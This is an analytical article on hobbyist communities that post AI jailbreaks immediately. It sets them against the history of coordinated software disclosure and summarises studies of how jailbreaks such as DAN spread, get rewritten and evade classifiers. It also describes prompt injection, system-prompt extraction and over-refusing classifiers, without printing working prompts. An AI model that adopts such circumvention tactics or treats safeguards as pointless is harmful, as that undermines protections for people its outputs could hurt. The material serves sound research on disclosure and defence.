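# Immediate public release of AI jailbreaks by hobbyist communities

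## What a jailbreak is, and how software security came to coordinate disclosure

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets an AI model to produce output its developer's safeguards are meant to block. The developer is the company that builds and runs the model, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A safeguard is any measure the developer takes against misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering, monitoring or restricting access. Some people who find jailbreaks are employed or contracted by developers. Hobbyists work independently and often post a working jailbreak on X, Reddit, Discord or GitHub as soon as they have it, without telling the developer first.

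Most people who find a security flaw in ordinary software tell the maker privately and publish later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Security researchers and software companies settled on it only after years of dispute, and many of the arguments about publishing jailbreaks were first made during that dispute.

### Safeguards, and how far a jailbreak gets past them

Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain kinds of requests. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Either can fail while the other works, so a user may get past a model's refusals and still get nothing dangerous because the classifier stops the exchange. An Anthropic spokesperson made this point to SecurityWeek in 2026, and described coaxing a model past its refusals as a longstanding limitation of nearly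 all large language models. The company would reserve the word "jailbreak" for something that defeats the core safeguards and gives real help with, say, a bioweapon. Hobbyists use the word more loosely, so a post announcing a jailbreak may describe only a way past refusals.

Anthropic's own figures show that classifiers make jailbreaks much less effective. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks got a model to answer 86% of normally blocked requests without classifiers and 4.4% with the first version. That version required 23.7% more computation and made the model refuse slightly more harmless questions. Its successor runs a simple check on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reduces the extra computation to about 1%. In 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one high-risk weakness in the newer system and no universal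 jailbreak.

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of blocked requests, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only a specific behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, adds a milder grade, the minor jailbreak. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within that margin. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most, and some models have many of them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (2026), by Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, describes research by one of the two that found tens to hundreds in two of four leading models. Finding them took only combinations of simple techniques that were already public.

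Reach is one part of severity. Anthropic also published a draft scale in 2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It starts with capability gain, which is what a jailbreak lets a person do beyond what available tools allow. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. A model that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it, even though the model has done the same thing in both cases. The scale also scores discoverability, giving zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential and the maximum to a public one. A hobbyist can therefore make a jailbreak more severe on this scale by posting it.

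### Secrecy, full disclosure and the first mailing lists

Someone who finds a software flaw can keep it secret or tell only the vendor (the software company, the counterpart of an AI developer), and the public may never hear of it. Full disclosure means publishing all the details immediately, without waiting for a fix. Coordinated disclosure means reporting the flaw privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed period. The embargo is that agreed period, during which those who know of the flaw keep it private.

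The choice between publishing a flaw and keeping it secret depends largely on how often other people independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. Secrecy protects users until the vendor has a fix if rediscovery is rare, but if it is common, attackers may well know about the flaw already, and secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning about it.

Organised reporting of software flaws began after the Morris worm hit the early internet in 1988. The US defence research agency DARPA then formed the Computer Emergency Response Team, as APRICOT's *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center* records. The team's coordination centre, CERT/CC, took in reports of flaws and worked with vendors on repairs, but tended to say little about the flaws publicly. The mailing list Bugtraq, which started in 1993, favoured publishing the details. In *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ*, its moderator,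 Aleph One (1996), invited detailed posts on holes in Unix systems, including programs that exploited them, along with patches and workarounds. Bugtraq's readers disagreed about how much to disclose and when. Hartman (1994), in *disclosure list announcement*, polled them and got 25 substantive answers: two opposed full disclosure, seven wanted it timed or staged, and three wanted everything published except trivial exploits.

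The fullest early defence of full disclosure is *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999). Rauch had a stake in the debate as a founder of the company that maintained Bugtraq. The essay objects that private reporting assumes the honest reporter found the flaw first, when attackers have sometimes known about it for months or years. Exploits had also repeatedly appeared between the private report and the patch, which suggested to Rauch that other people were finding the same flaws. Rauch conceded that publication puts dangerous code into irresponsible hands, but thought nobody could say how much damage the same flaws would have done had they stayed secret. The essay uses "full disclosure" more broadly than people do now. Bugtraq encouraged its members to notify the vendor before posting, and many did, which would pass for coordination today.

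Publishing their findings also helped hackers of the 1990s establish themselves as employable security experts, as Goerzen and Coleman recount in *Wearing Many Hats*.

### Rules for reporting, and the fight over exploit code

In June 2000 a researcher known as rain forest puppy posted *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* to Bugtraq, partly because vendors had complained that nobody gave them a chance. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* followed in October, after readers had sent more than 400 suggestions. Under this version, the finder emails the vendor and waits five working days. The vendor needs to reply in that time but does not have to produce a fix. If the vendor stays silent, it can expect the finder to publish. If it replies, it gets more time, provided it sends a status report at least every five working days. In return, the finder helps to reproduce the problem. The policy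 encourages the vendor to credit the finder and publish jointly, but strongly discourages payment, which could look like extortion.

In the same month, CERT/CC moved toward the middle from the other side, giving up indefinite silence about flaws. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active attacks. ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) quoted Hernan on an industry "moving away from polar extremes". CERT/CC still would not publish exploit code, which would have given readers the means to use the flaws.

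In 2001 a series of worms, including Code Red and Nimda, caused damage that Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, put in the billions of dollars. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), Culp blamed researchers who published step-by-step exploits. He wrote that every one of the worms used a flaw that had published instructions for exploiting it, and that some had copied the exploit code and even the file names. He argued that administrators need the patch but not those instructions. He also argued that publication had not scared people into protecting themselves, since few had installed the patches, though some had been out for as much as a year.

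The copied code is strong evidence that publication helped the worms' makers, but weaker evidence for an embargo, because the attacks came after the fixes, when an embargo would normally have ended. Culp was asking for permanent limits on how much was published, rather than a delay.

The security writer Bruce Schneier replied within weeks, in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), that Microsoft was leading a campaign to restrict information about flaws. In July 2002 Len Rose opened Full-Disclosure, a rival to the Bugtraq list, with a launch notice saying that Bugtraq had changed for the worse. *List Charter* (Cartwright and Rose, 2002) left the new list unmoderated and allowed exploit code. A successor to the list, described in Nmap's *Fulldisclosure*, supports researchers' right to decide how to disclose their own bugs, which is much the same right that hobbyist jailbreakers exercise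 when they post immediately.

Schneier's best-known case for full disclosure, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (January 2007), is an argument about incentives. A flaw mostly hurts the vendor's customers, so the vendor has little reason to spend money on fixing it until it becomes a public embarrassment. In Schneier's account, companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately and sometimes threatened to sue them. When researchers announced a flaw without details, companies called it theoretical. Companies began to fix flaws once complete details came out. Schneier accepted that giving the vendor a head start was a good idea, but only as long as full disclosure remained the threat behind it. A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog had already objected to an earlier, blunter version of this view, arguing that it is the threat of disclosure that makes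 vendors fix flaws, but by 2007 the two positions were close.

### Deadlines and why coordination became usual

The remaining question was how much time a vendor should get to fix a flaw. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), which used the term then current, proposed a limit of 60 days for critical flaws. According to iTnews' *Google*, one reason was a growing number of attacks through flaws that had been reported but not fixed. In the same month, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the word "responsible", which had implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft explained that the endless debate between the two camps got in the way of protecting customers.

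Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, then adopted a standard 90-day deadline. In 2015, after talks with vendors, it added a 14-day grace period. Project Zero (2019) lists extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and Willis (2020) reported that vendors were by then fixing 97.7% of the team's findings in time.

A firm deadline gives each side something it had argued for. The vendor gets a quiet period to repair the flaw, and the finder gets a publication date that the vendor cannot put off indefinitely. This preserves Schneier's threat and limits the time in which rediscovery can do harm. Vendors also began to offer inducements. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws under set rules, and safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith within stated rules. Some bounties come with a non-disclosure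 agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids participants to reveal what was found or discussed. An NDA with no end date brings back the secrecy that deadlines had replaced. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* says traditional computing has reached a reasonable rhythm in which most researchers allow vendors some time, but it makes no such claim for AI.

### Where a jailbreak differs from a software bug

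CERT/CC could announce a flaw and hold back the exploit because the two were separate. A jailbreak is often plain text that any reader can paste into a chat window. Some are harder to use, and Anthropic's draft scale distinguishes techniques that work on the first or second try from those that take skilled prompting and many retries. But when the text is the exploit, Culp's compromise of describing the problem without giving instructions for exploiting it leaves very little to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want developers to allow far more openness, still consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media before a fix.

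The people at risk are different too. Rauch's administrators could read about a hole and switch off the affected service that afternoon. With a jailbreak, the user is the potential attacker, and the potential victim is usually a stranger with nothing to install. Immediate publication therefore helps defenders less than it did on Bugtraq, although Schneier's argument about pressure on the company still applies. Fixes are easier to deploy when a developer runs its model on its own servers, because it can change the safeguards for everybody at once. There is no equivalent of the year-old patches that nobody had installed. The exception is open-weight models, which people download and run themselves, because the developer cannot alter copies it has already released.

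A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. ("Universal" refers to the range of requests a jailbreak works on, not the number of models.) Software security never fully solved the problem of coordinating disclosure when several vendors share a flaw. In November 2000, rain forest puppy asked what should happen if two of three affected vendors have patches but the third is months away from one. Waiting would knowingly leave the first two vendors' customers exposed, while releasing would expose the third's. Project Zero granted one of its rare extensions, to 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, which affected processors from more than one manufacturer. With machine learning, it can be hard even to know whom to notify. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, a standard method, and could not identify the companies whose products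 were affected.

A patch can permanently remove a programming error, but a jailbreak may be harder to fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier against one reported Fable 5 jailbreak. It blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests, and the figure doesn't measure how well it blocks reworded versions. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust, and notes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The dispute matters for embargoes because a 90-day deadline depends on the vendor being able to finish the repair, and Anthropic's draft scale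 allows for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability of the model and have no near-term fix.

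## How jailbreaks are posted, improved and passed on

A hobbyist's jailbreak usually becomes public as a post in an online community, where other people try it, argue about whether it works, change it and copy it elsewhere. The fullest record of this process dates from 2023, when ChatGPT was new. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts (the texts people give a chatbot) that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks. The models of that year are long out of date, but the study still shows how the habit of public sharing formed and who took part.

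### Who posted jailbreaks in 2023

The prompts came from 14 sources: three forums on Reddit, six servers (group chats) on Discord, three websites where people share prompts, and two existing datasets. Shen and colleagues relied mostly on the communities' own labels, treating any post its author had tagged "jailbreak" as a candidate and then reviewing it. As a check, three people independently labelled 200 of the jailbreaks and 200 of the ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly. The study has almost no material from X, only part of a set of 50 prompts recovered from images, none of which was a jailbreak.

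Communities used the label "jailbreak" loosely. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts marked as jailbreaks in the dataset from Shen's project and confirmed only about 900 as universal jailbreaks. Many of the rest were long role-play stories written to get explicit text out of a model and useless for any other request. Piet and colleagues started from more entries than the 1,405, so their proportion does not apply exactly to that set. Still, a good part of what people shared as jailbreaks in 2023 was probably closer to interactive fiction than to a general way past the safeguards.

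Of 7,308 accounts that shared prompts of any kind, 803 shared a jailbreak, and 632 of those (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that most were amateurs, and note that commenters often ended up discussing whether the prompt worked at all.

A small core of 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for over 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific refined and shared 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from prompts for GPT-3.5 to ones for newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Together, the 28 accounts shared about 250 jailbreaks at most, so the great majority came from people who posted rarely. A developer could get to know a few dozen regulars, but would have a harder time reaching someone who posts a single jailbreak and may not know that there is anywhere to report it.

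### From one forum to the next

To trace how jailbreaks spread, Shen and colleagues compared the wording of all 1,405 jailbreaks and grouped those that closely resembled each other. They call the 131 resulting groups "communities", but these are families of texts, not groups of people. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, two accounts shared such a family on two sources over 42 days before it disappeared. The 11 larger families were each shared by an average of 24 accounts on seven sources over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that the larger families may have spread further because people copy and vary a jailbreak once it has proved effective.

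The most widely spread family began with a prompt called DAN, short for "do anything now". It first appears in the data on 8 January 2023, on a Reddit forum for sharing ChatGPT prompts of all kinds. About a month later, variants appeared on other Reddit forums and on Discord. The family stopped spreading after October 2023, perhaps because OpenAI and other developers kept patching against it.

Other jailbreaks generally also spread outward from Reddit or Discord. They tended to reach websites that collect prompts last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Anybody at OpenAI who read the forums would often have seen a jailbreak about three weeks before it reached the sites where a casual user could look one up. Reddit and Discord carried most of the jailbreaks each month until August 2023, but from September more than 75% were on websites, and newer families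 often appeared there first, which removed that head start. The main site was FlowGPT, where users upload prompts and state which model each is for. It supplied 405 of the jailbreaks, more than any other source, and two of the larger families appeared only there.

### Voting, copying and rewriting

Another of the websites, JailbreakChat, existed only to collect jailbreaks. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set it up in early 2023. According to *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added new ones. Visitors could submit their own prompts, try other people's and vote them up or down according to how well they worked. Albert also wrote a newsletter with several thousand followers and posted about jailbreaks on Twitter (now X), where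 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of his tweets. The wider community that Metz describes included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors.

Shen and colleagues counted only 79 jailbreaks on the site and found no updates after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues say its maintenance ended in 2024. Its votes are the best surviving evidence of how the popularity of jailbreaks changed. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 archived copies of the site from February to December 2023 and tracked the votes for 76 universal jailbreaks.

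The researchers had no record of which jailbreaks people actually used, so they modelled daily use from the votes. Half of the uses in the model come from novices, who pick a jailbreak with probability proportional to *v*, its upvotes minus its downvotes. The site listed prompts in order of *v*, so a newcomer would see the popular ones first. The other half come from experienced users, who follow trends and pick in proportion to how fast *v* is rising. In the modelled data, different jailbreaks dominated at different times of the year. Some of that turnover comes from the assumption that experienced users choose whatever is gaining votes, but the real votes also shifted from one prompt to another.

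Piet and colleagues also measured how much the jailbreaks themselves changed. They trained a detector on the first month of their data and ran it on the following nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so the newer ones did differ, but most were still similar enough to the old ones to be recognised. A second detector, retrained every week on its own predictions without new human labels, kept up almost perfectly. This method would have failed if hobbyists had regularly invented completely new jailbreaks, so in 2023, at least, they mostly improved jailbreaks by rewriting existing ones.

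The rewriting made prompts longer. In Shen and colleagues' data, the average jailbreak was 555 tokens (word fragments) long, one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt. The length peaked in the three months when OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) appears to contradict this, but it provides little evidence about the prompts that hobbyists polish and post on forums. Creo and colleagues analysed about 104,000 of the 2.2 million chatbot conversations they had assembled, and found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal chats. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak whenever software rated both the user's text and the model's answer as toxic. This measure would include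 an exchange of insults and might miss a politely worded request for weapon instructions. Their "jailbreaking communities" were participants in events at the hacker conference DEF CON and users of a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations.

Creo and colleagues think most users are stuck at a fairly low level of sophistication, and worry that researchers could publish something better that laypeople then copy. Hobbyists' public collections of jailbreaks raise the same concern, because people can copy and paste a good jailbreak without the months of practice it may take to write one.

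Not all of the skill can be copied, though. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with two prominent jailbreakers, distinguishes single-message templates, which are easy to pass on, from jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. The conversational kind depends on how the jailbreaker responds to each of the model's answers, and the interview describes jailbreaking as 99% intuition. Piet and colleagues left multi-message jailbreaks out of their data, so their findings about gradual change apply only to templates.

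### The communities in 2025 and 2026

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a system to monitor Reddit, Discord, GitHub and X, and used it to gather 198 attacks between January and May 2025. Drawing on earlier research, they describe a rough division of labour between the platforms. People share first findings on Reddit, test them together on Discord and collect the ones that work on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Accounts with large followings publicise them on X.

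They also tested the attacks on nine commercial models and found that success on one model often did not carry over to another. By contrast, Shen and colleagues found in 2023 that the best prompts written for ChatGPT got answers to more than 90% of forbidden questions on four other companies' models. The two studies used different prompts and tests, so their results are only loosely comparable. Still, the difference is consistent with some communities having since formed around a single developer's models.

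One of these is r/ClaudeAIJailbreak, a Reddit forum about Anthropic's Claude. Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, report 37,000 weekly visitors and 148 weekly contributions, or about 250 visitors for each contribution, so almost everybody there comes to read. One of the most widely discussed jailbreaks on the forum is a suite of prompts by a single author, who distributes it through Reddit, GitHub and a personal website. The author releases new versions and has written a different suite for a newer Claude model. This one person does most of what Gasmi and colleagues divide among platforms, and the maintenance resembles that of a small software project.

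BASI, a Discord server for jailbreaking, prompt writing and red-teaming (attacking a system in order to test it), is the largest dedicated community with a recent member count. In 2026 Discord listed 53,423 members, of whom 7,325 were online. Latent Space had earlier reported 40,000. Discord calls its counts approximate, and they may include people who joined but never posted. The same directory listed 13,916 members for Gray Swan Arena, a server where people compete for prizes by jailbreaking models. Another Discord listing gave 33,753 for FlowGPT's server, which covers prompts in general.

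John V, one of the two people in the Latent Space interview, co-founded BASI. The other, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, publishes L1B3RT4S (read "Libertas"), a collection of jailbreak templates on GitHub. JailbreakChat gathered prompts from many people and let them vote, whereas L1B3RT4S is mainly known as the work of one prominent author. Its readers can copy the whole collection, so a template may stay in circulation even if the original disappears.

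Models may also be trained on published prompts. In its summary of the interview, Latent Space claims that a distinctive line of text from Pliny's prompts now appears unrequested in AI-generated WhatsApp messages because models learned it in training. The summary includes no measurements to support this.

Pliny and John V also belong to BT6, a far smaller group than BASI. According to Latent Space, BT6 has 28 members, admitted in two rounds after vetting for skill and integrity, much as a professional security team might vet its own. Such teams usually accept confidentiality, but BT6 favours open publication and turns down work whose data it could not release.

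### How many people try to jailbreak a chatbot

Forum statistics count only people who post or visit, so they leave out anyone who tries to get around a refusal privately. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed ordinary users directly for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample matched to the population by age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot at least weekly. Grosse and Ebert collected full answers from 906 of these regular users, after excluding people who failed a quality check or rushed through the questions.

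The survey avoided the word "jailbreak". It asked people whether the chatbot had ever intentionally refused an answer or a task, then asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to get it to produce something it had at first refused on purpose. Of these, 114 said they had tried once and 117 said they had tried several times. Together, these 231 people make up about 25% of the whole sample, 28% of those who answered the questions, and about two-thirds of those who had ever met a refusal.

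The survey question is worded so broadly that it covers anyone who tried to get an answer the chatbot refused at first, even by asking again more politely or explaining that the question was for a school project. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. Another said that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. The question also doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Grosse and Ebert themselves wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would describe most cases better than "jailbreaking".

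Respondents could give more than one motive. Exploring the chatbot's capabilities and limits (129 people), having fun (121) and getting the information (120) were about equally common. Men were over-represented among those who had tried, as were people who rated themselves as good with chatbots, but neither trait predicted the behaviour in the regression analysis.

The rate is much lower in chat logs. Piet and colleagues searched a public collection of real conversations for universal jailbreaks and found 54, against 19,650 harmless prompts, or fewer than three in a thousand. Their search would have missed jailbreaks that failed to produce harmful text on the model they used for checking. It also counted prompts, whereas the survey counted people, so someone who tried a jailbreak once in 2023 and has sent only harmless prompts since would count toward the survey's 25% but add at most one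 jailbreak to the logs.

The survey had no questions about where people got their methods or whether they passed them on, so it cannot show how many rely on published jailbreaks. But its results suggest that the people who write and publish jailbreaks are a tiny fraction of those who ever push back against a refusal, most of whom probably only need to reword their request once.

### Jailbreaks that people keep to themselves

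Some communities share jailbreaks freely among their members but try to keep them from outsiders. Shen and colleagues found a family of prompts they named "Anarchy" that first appeared on Discord in April 2023. It took 109 days to reach a website and 142 days to reach Reddit. After reading the Discord comments, the researchers concluded that the delay may have been intentional, because users had asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection.

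People who want to keep using a jailbreak have a reason to hide it, because a public post gives the developer its text. The developer can then train the model to refuse the jailbreak or train a classifier to recognise it. Unlike an embargo, this secrecy is meant to keep the developer from learning about the jailbreak.

A jailbreak shared only within a group is hard to keep secret for long if many people use it. The developer runs the model, so it can look for jailbreaks in users' conversations. Piet and colleagues built a monitor that picks out exchanges in which the model gave a harmful answer, separates the reusable part of the prompt from the specific request, and tests that part with ten other harmful requests. They expect such a monitor to miss some first uses but to catch a jailbreak soon after it becomes popular. The secret can also end if someone outside the group discovers the same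 jailbreak independently.

A publicly posted jailbreak reaches thousands of people and the developer on the same day, while a small group can keep using a secret one until the developer notices it or somebody leaks it. The discoverability score in Anthropic's draft scale captures wide public exposure better than it captures months of use by a few determined people.

Posting everything, as JailbreakChat's contributors did and Pliny does with L1B3RT4S, lets anyone, including the model's developer, test a jailbreak. But public collections can make exceptions. SourcePulse's *Awesome_GPT_Super_Prompting*, a short profile of a GitHub list of prompts, mentions a policy of removing "secret" prompts on request, though it is unclear from the profile whether this is mainly about jailbreaks.

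A finder can also post the result without the method, for example a screenshot of an answer that the model should have refused. This earns the finder some credit without giving anyone a working tool, but readers can't tell whether the screenshot shows a real jailbreak, a doctored image or a lucky one-off. A developer could therefore dismiss it, much as Schneier's software companies dismissed flaws announced without details. The developer may also be able to search its own logs for the answer in the screenshot and find the prompt that produced it, which a company selling boxed software could not have done. It is unclear how common such posts are. Shen and colleagues collected only posts that contained a prompt, so their figures exclude bare screenshots.

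Private trading means passing a jailbreak to selected people in return for money, access or another jailbreak. The members of the "Anarchy" servers kept their jailbreaks secret from outsiders but shared them with the whole group, so they were not trading. Evidence of selling is thin, as expected for a private activity. Shen and colleagues mention that jailbreak prompts increasingly appear in underground services built on public models. They also noticed that some users of prompt-sharing websites had begun to bundle a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a service, while forums were used more to advertise it. Customers of such a service never have to see the prompt. A public post of the same jailbreak would hurt the seller by giving the product away and helping the developer block it.

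## Why hobbyists say they publish at once

Posting a jailbreak for free means giving up the money from selling it, and perhaps the jailbreak itself, since the developer can read the post and patch it. Hobbyists who have explained why they post anyway give six main reasons. Some object to the rules that safeguards enforce, or think the public should see how weak the safeguards are. Some hope that publicity will force repairs, or want an open collection of jailbreaks that anybody can use to test models. They also argue that attackers learn little from a post, and a few talk about setting the model itself free. Coordinated disclosure would let all of them publish eventually, so to justify posting immediately, they also have to explain what would be lost by waiting.

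Most of the explanations come from a few people who are used to giving them, above all Pliny the Liberator. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed a wider range of people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They spoke to 28 people who attacked language models, starting with the most active in online discussions and asking each to suggest others. The participants' employers ranged from Microsoft and Google to a cannabis farm, and some participants tested models professionally. People who post a single jailbreak and disappear are harder to find and interview, although they were the great majority in Shen and colleagues' data.

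### Objections to the rules

Alex Albert, the student who ran JailbreakChat, asked in Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*, "Why does OpenAI get to determine what the model can and can't say?" Albert added that if the company does decide, it should be open and specific about its values and let the public comment on them. Pliny objected more broadly, saying on a technology podcast that "information wants to be free and it probably should be in most cases" (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript*, 2025). Pliny accused the companies of seeing themselves as "the arbiters of that which is acceptable, of morality itself".

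Safeguards do block harmless work. Pliny told TWiT that a chemistry professor could no longer use Claude for research because a classifier kept refusing benign requests, so Pliny used a jailbreak to get the information. Pliny did not name the professor and was unsure of the details, but the safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers makes such refusals plausible. In a milder case, Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Metz in 2023 that ChatGPT would predict the winner of a college basketball tournament only after a jailbreak.

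A universal jailbreak does far more than is needed to address this complaint. Someone who only wants a basketball forecast gets a tool that also works on requests for weapon instructions. Pliny allowed that there are "maybe a few exceptions" to the freedom of information, but a universal jailbreak works on those too, and the person who posts it can't control how readers use it. Pliny could have helped the professor by passing on the answer and keeping the method private.

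Publishing may even lead to more refusals, because a classifier trained to block a new jailbreak can also block more requests that are harmless, as Anthropic's did after the Fable 5 report. A chemist whose requests were only just allowed before a post could find them blocked a week later. Pliny would blame the developer, with some justification, because the developer chooses how widely to block, but anyone who regularly posts jailbreaks can predict that reaction.

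Albert's complaint about who makes the rules is harder to dismiss. A handful of companies decide, largely on their own, what their models will discuss with hundreds of millions of people. But a jailbreak doesn't open up that process, because it lets one anonymous person overrule the company, and the public has no more influence over that person than over OpenAI. Pliny also extracts and publishes system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user's first message. Pliny compared the collection to an ingredient list for something that more than a billion people now consume. This project seems to address Albert's complaint better, because readers can use it to find out what some of the rules are and argue about them.

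Protest, however, is one of the few reasons for immediate release that a delay would undermine. If the aim is to let people use a model without its restrictions, an embargo gives the developer time to fix the jailbreak before anyone benefits from it.

### Showing the public that safeguards fail

P10, an anonymous interviewee in a study by Inie and colleagues, worried that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought he could keep ever more powerful AI under control. P10 wanted Altman and everyone else to understand that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately". Pliny gave a similar reason to VentureBeat (2024), hoping to spread awareness of what current models can do and to convince people that guardrails are "relatively fruitless endeavors".

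Developers have commercial reasons to describe their safeguards as strong, and outsiders can hardly check this without attacking the model. Some readers can also act on what they learn. Another participant, P13, told Inie and colleagues about a website that generated illustrated children's stories. It was open to prompt injection, in which someone inserts their own instructions into the text that an AI application processes. P13 argued that as long as nobody has a fix, there are "some applications that you shouldn't build". A company that hears about the weakness in time can drop the product, much as Rauch's administrators could switch off a vulnerable service. But explaining an attack is also risky. P13 had described this one to an acquaintance, who promptly used it to make the website produce pictures of beheadings.

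People can learn that a safeguard has failed without seeing the prompt that defeated it. A screenshot alone proves little, but a third party can test the claim. Vaibhav Kumar, then a master's student at Georgia Tech, found a GPT-4 jailbreak less than two days after the model's release and gave a set of prompts to Vice. Its reporter ran them, described the answers and outlined the method, but did not print the prompts. A year later, VentureBeat printed one of Pliny's prompts in full, and its readers learned very little more about GPT-4o's weakness than a description would have told them.

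A successful jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it fails or how much work an attacker has to put in. Anthropic's classifiers stop most of the jailbreaks that get past a model's own refusals, which is hard to reconcile with "fruitless". Pliny's favourite test is to ask for a methamphetamine recipe because, as Pliny told TWiT, the answer is easy to verify. For the same reason, it is a poor test of whether a jailbroken model would help with something that Pliny could not recognise at a glance. Even a run of successful jailbreaks does not measure how many harmful requests the safeguards stop, so it does not prove that "the whole notion of safe AI is a fallacy". After the interview, the host, Leo Laporte, recalled that Steve Gibson of the podcast *Security Now* had drawn that conclusion from Pliny's jailbreaks.

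People form their opinion of a new model in its first days. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 one morning in May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it at 2:29 that afternoon. A warning published after a 90-day embargo may concern a model that many users have already left for its successor. Timing is therefore a good reason to announce a failure early, but a weaker reason to publish the prompt early, since the finder could announce the failure on the first day and release the prompt later.

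### Publicity as pressure

Schneier argued that software companies fixed flaws only when publicity embarrassed them. The jailbreakers in these interviews come close to that argument but seldom make it outright. Pliny told TWiT that AI companies' incentives favour short-term benchmark scores and public relations over long-term safety. Pliny had earlier told VentureBeat that "offense is the best defense" and that testing models this way is the best chance to find and patch harmful flaws before they get out of hand. Kumar told Vice that OpenAI needed to take testing more seriously and start a bug bounty. At the time, the company accepted bug reports but didn't pay for them.

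Kumar's case is some evidence that publicity leads to fixes. When Vice ran the prompts a week after receiving them, several answers had changed. A request about overdosing on pills, for example, now produced advice on overcoming addiction. Kumar also found it harder to get hate speech about minorities and said "that is great, work has been done". But OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions, so it is unclear whether the company was reacting to Kumar, to a journalist's interest or to something in its own logs.

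This kind of pressure only makes sense as a second step, and Schneier and rain forest puppy both treated it that way. Someone who posts a jailbreak four hours after a launch cannot know whether the developer would have ignored a private report. The argument is much stronger for someone who has tried to report a jailbreak without success, or whose finding the developer's reporting programme does not accept.

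Pliny's own experience also weakens the claim that publishing jailbreaks gets them fixed. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that, to their knowledge, no developer had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks. When people complained that a prompt had stopped working, retrying it a few times or changing a couple of words usually made it work again. In late 2025 Pliny told TWiT, with some surprise, that many techniques still worked a year after publication. VentureBeat did report that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt, but both accounts could be true if OpenAI blocked only that exact text and not close variants. Either way, someone who believes published jailbreaks keep working for years can't also argue that publication gets them fixed. How quickly developers actually respond is a separate question, and there is better evidence on it than one jailbreaker's impressions.

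### Testing models in the open

Albert told Vice that "the more people testing the models, the better". Pliny likes to say that many hands make light work, and told Latent Space that the companies do not have enough researchers to explore their models alone. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed publicly in 2023, writing that "democratized red teaming" was one reason the company released its models, as Metz reported.

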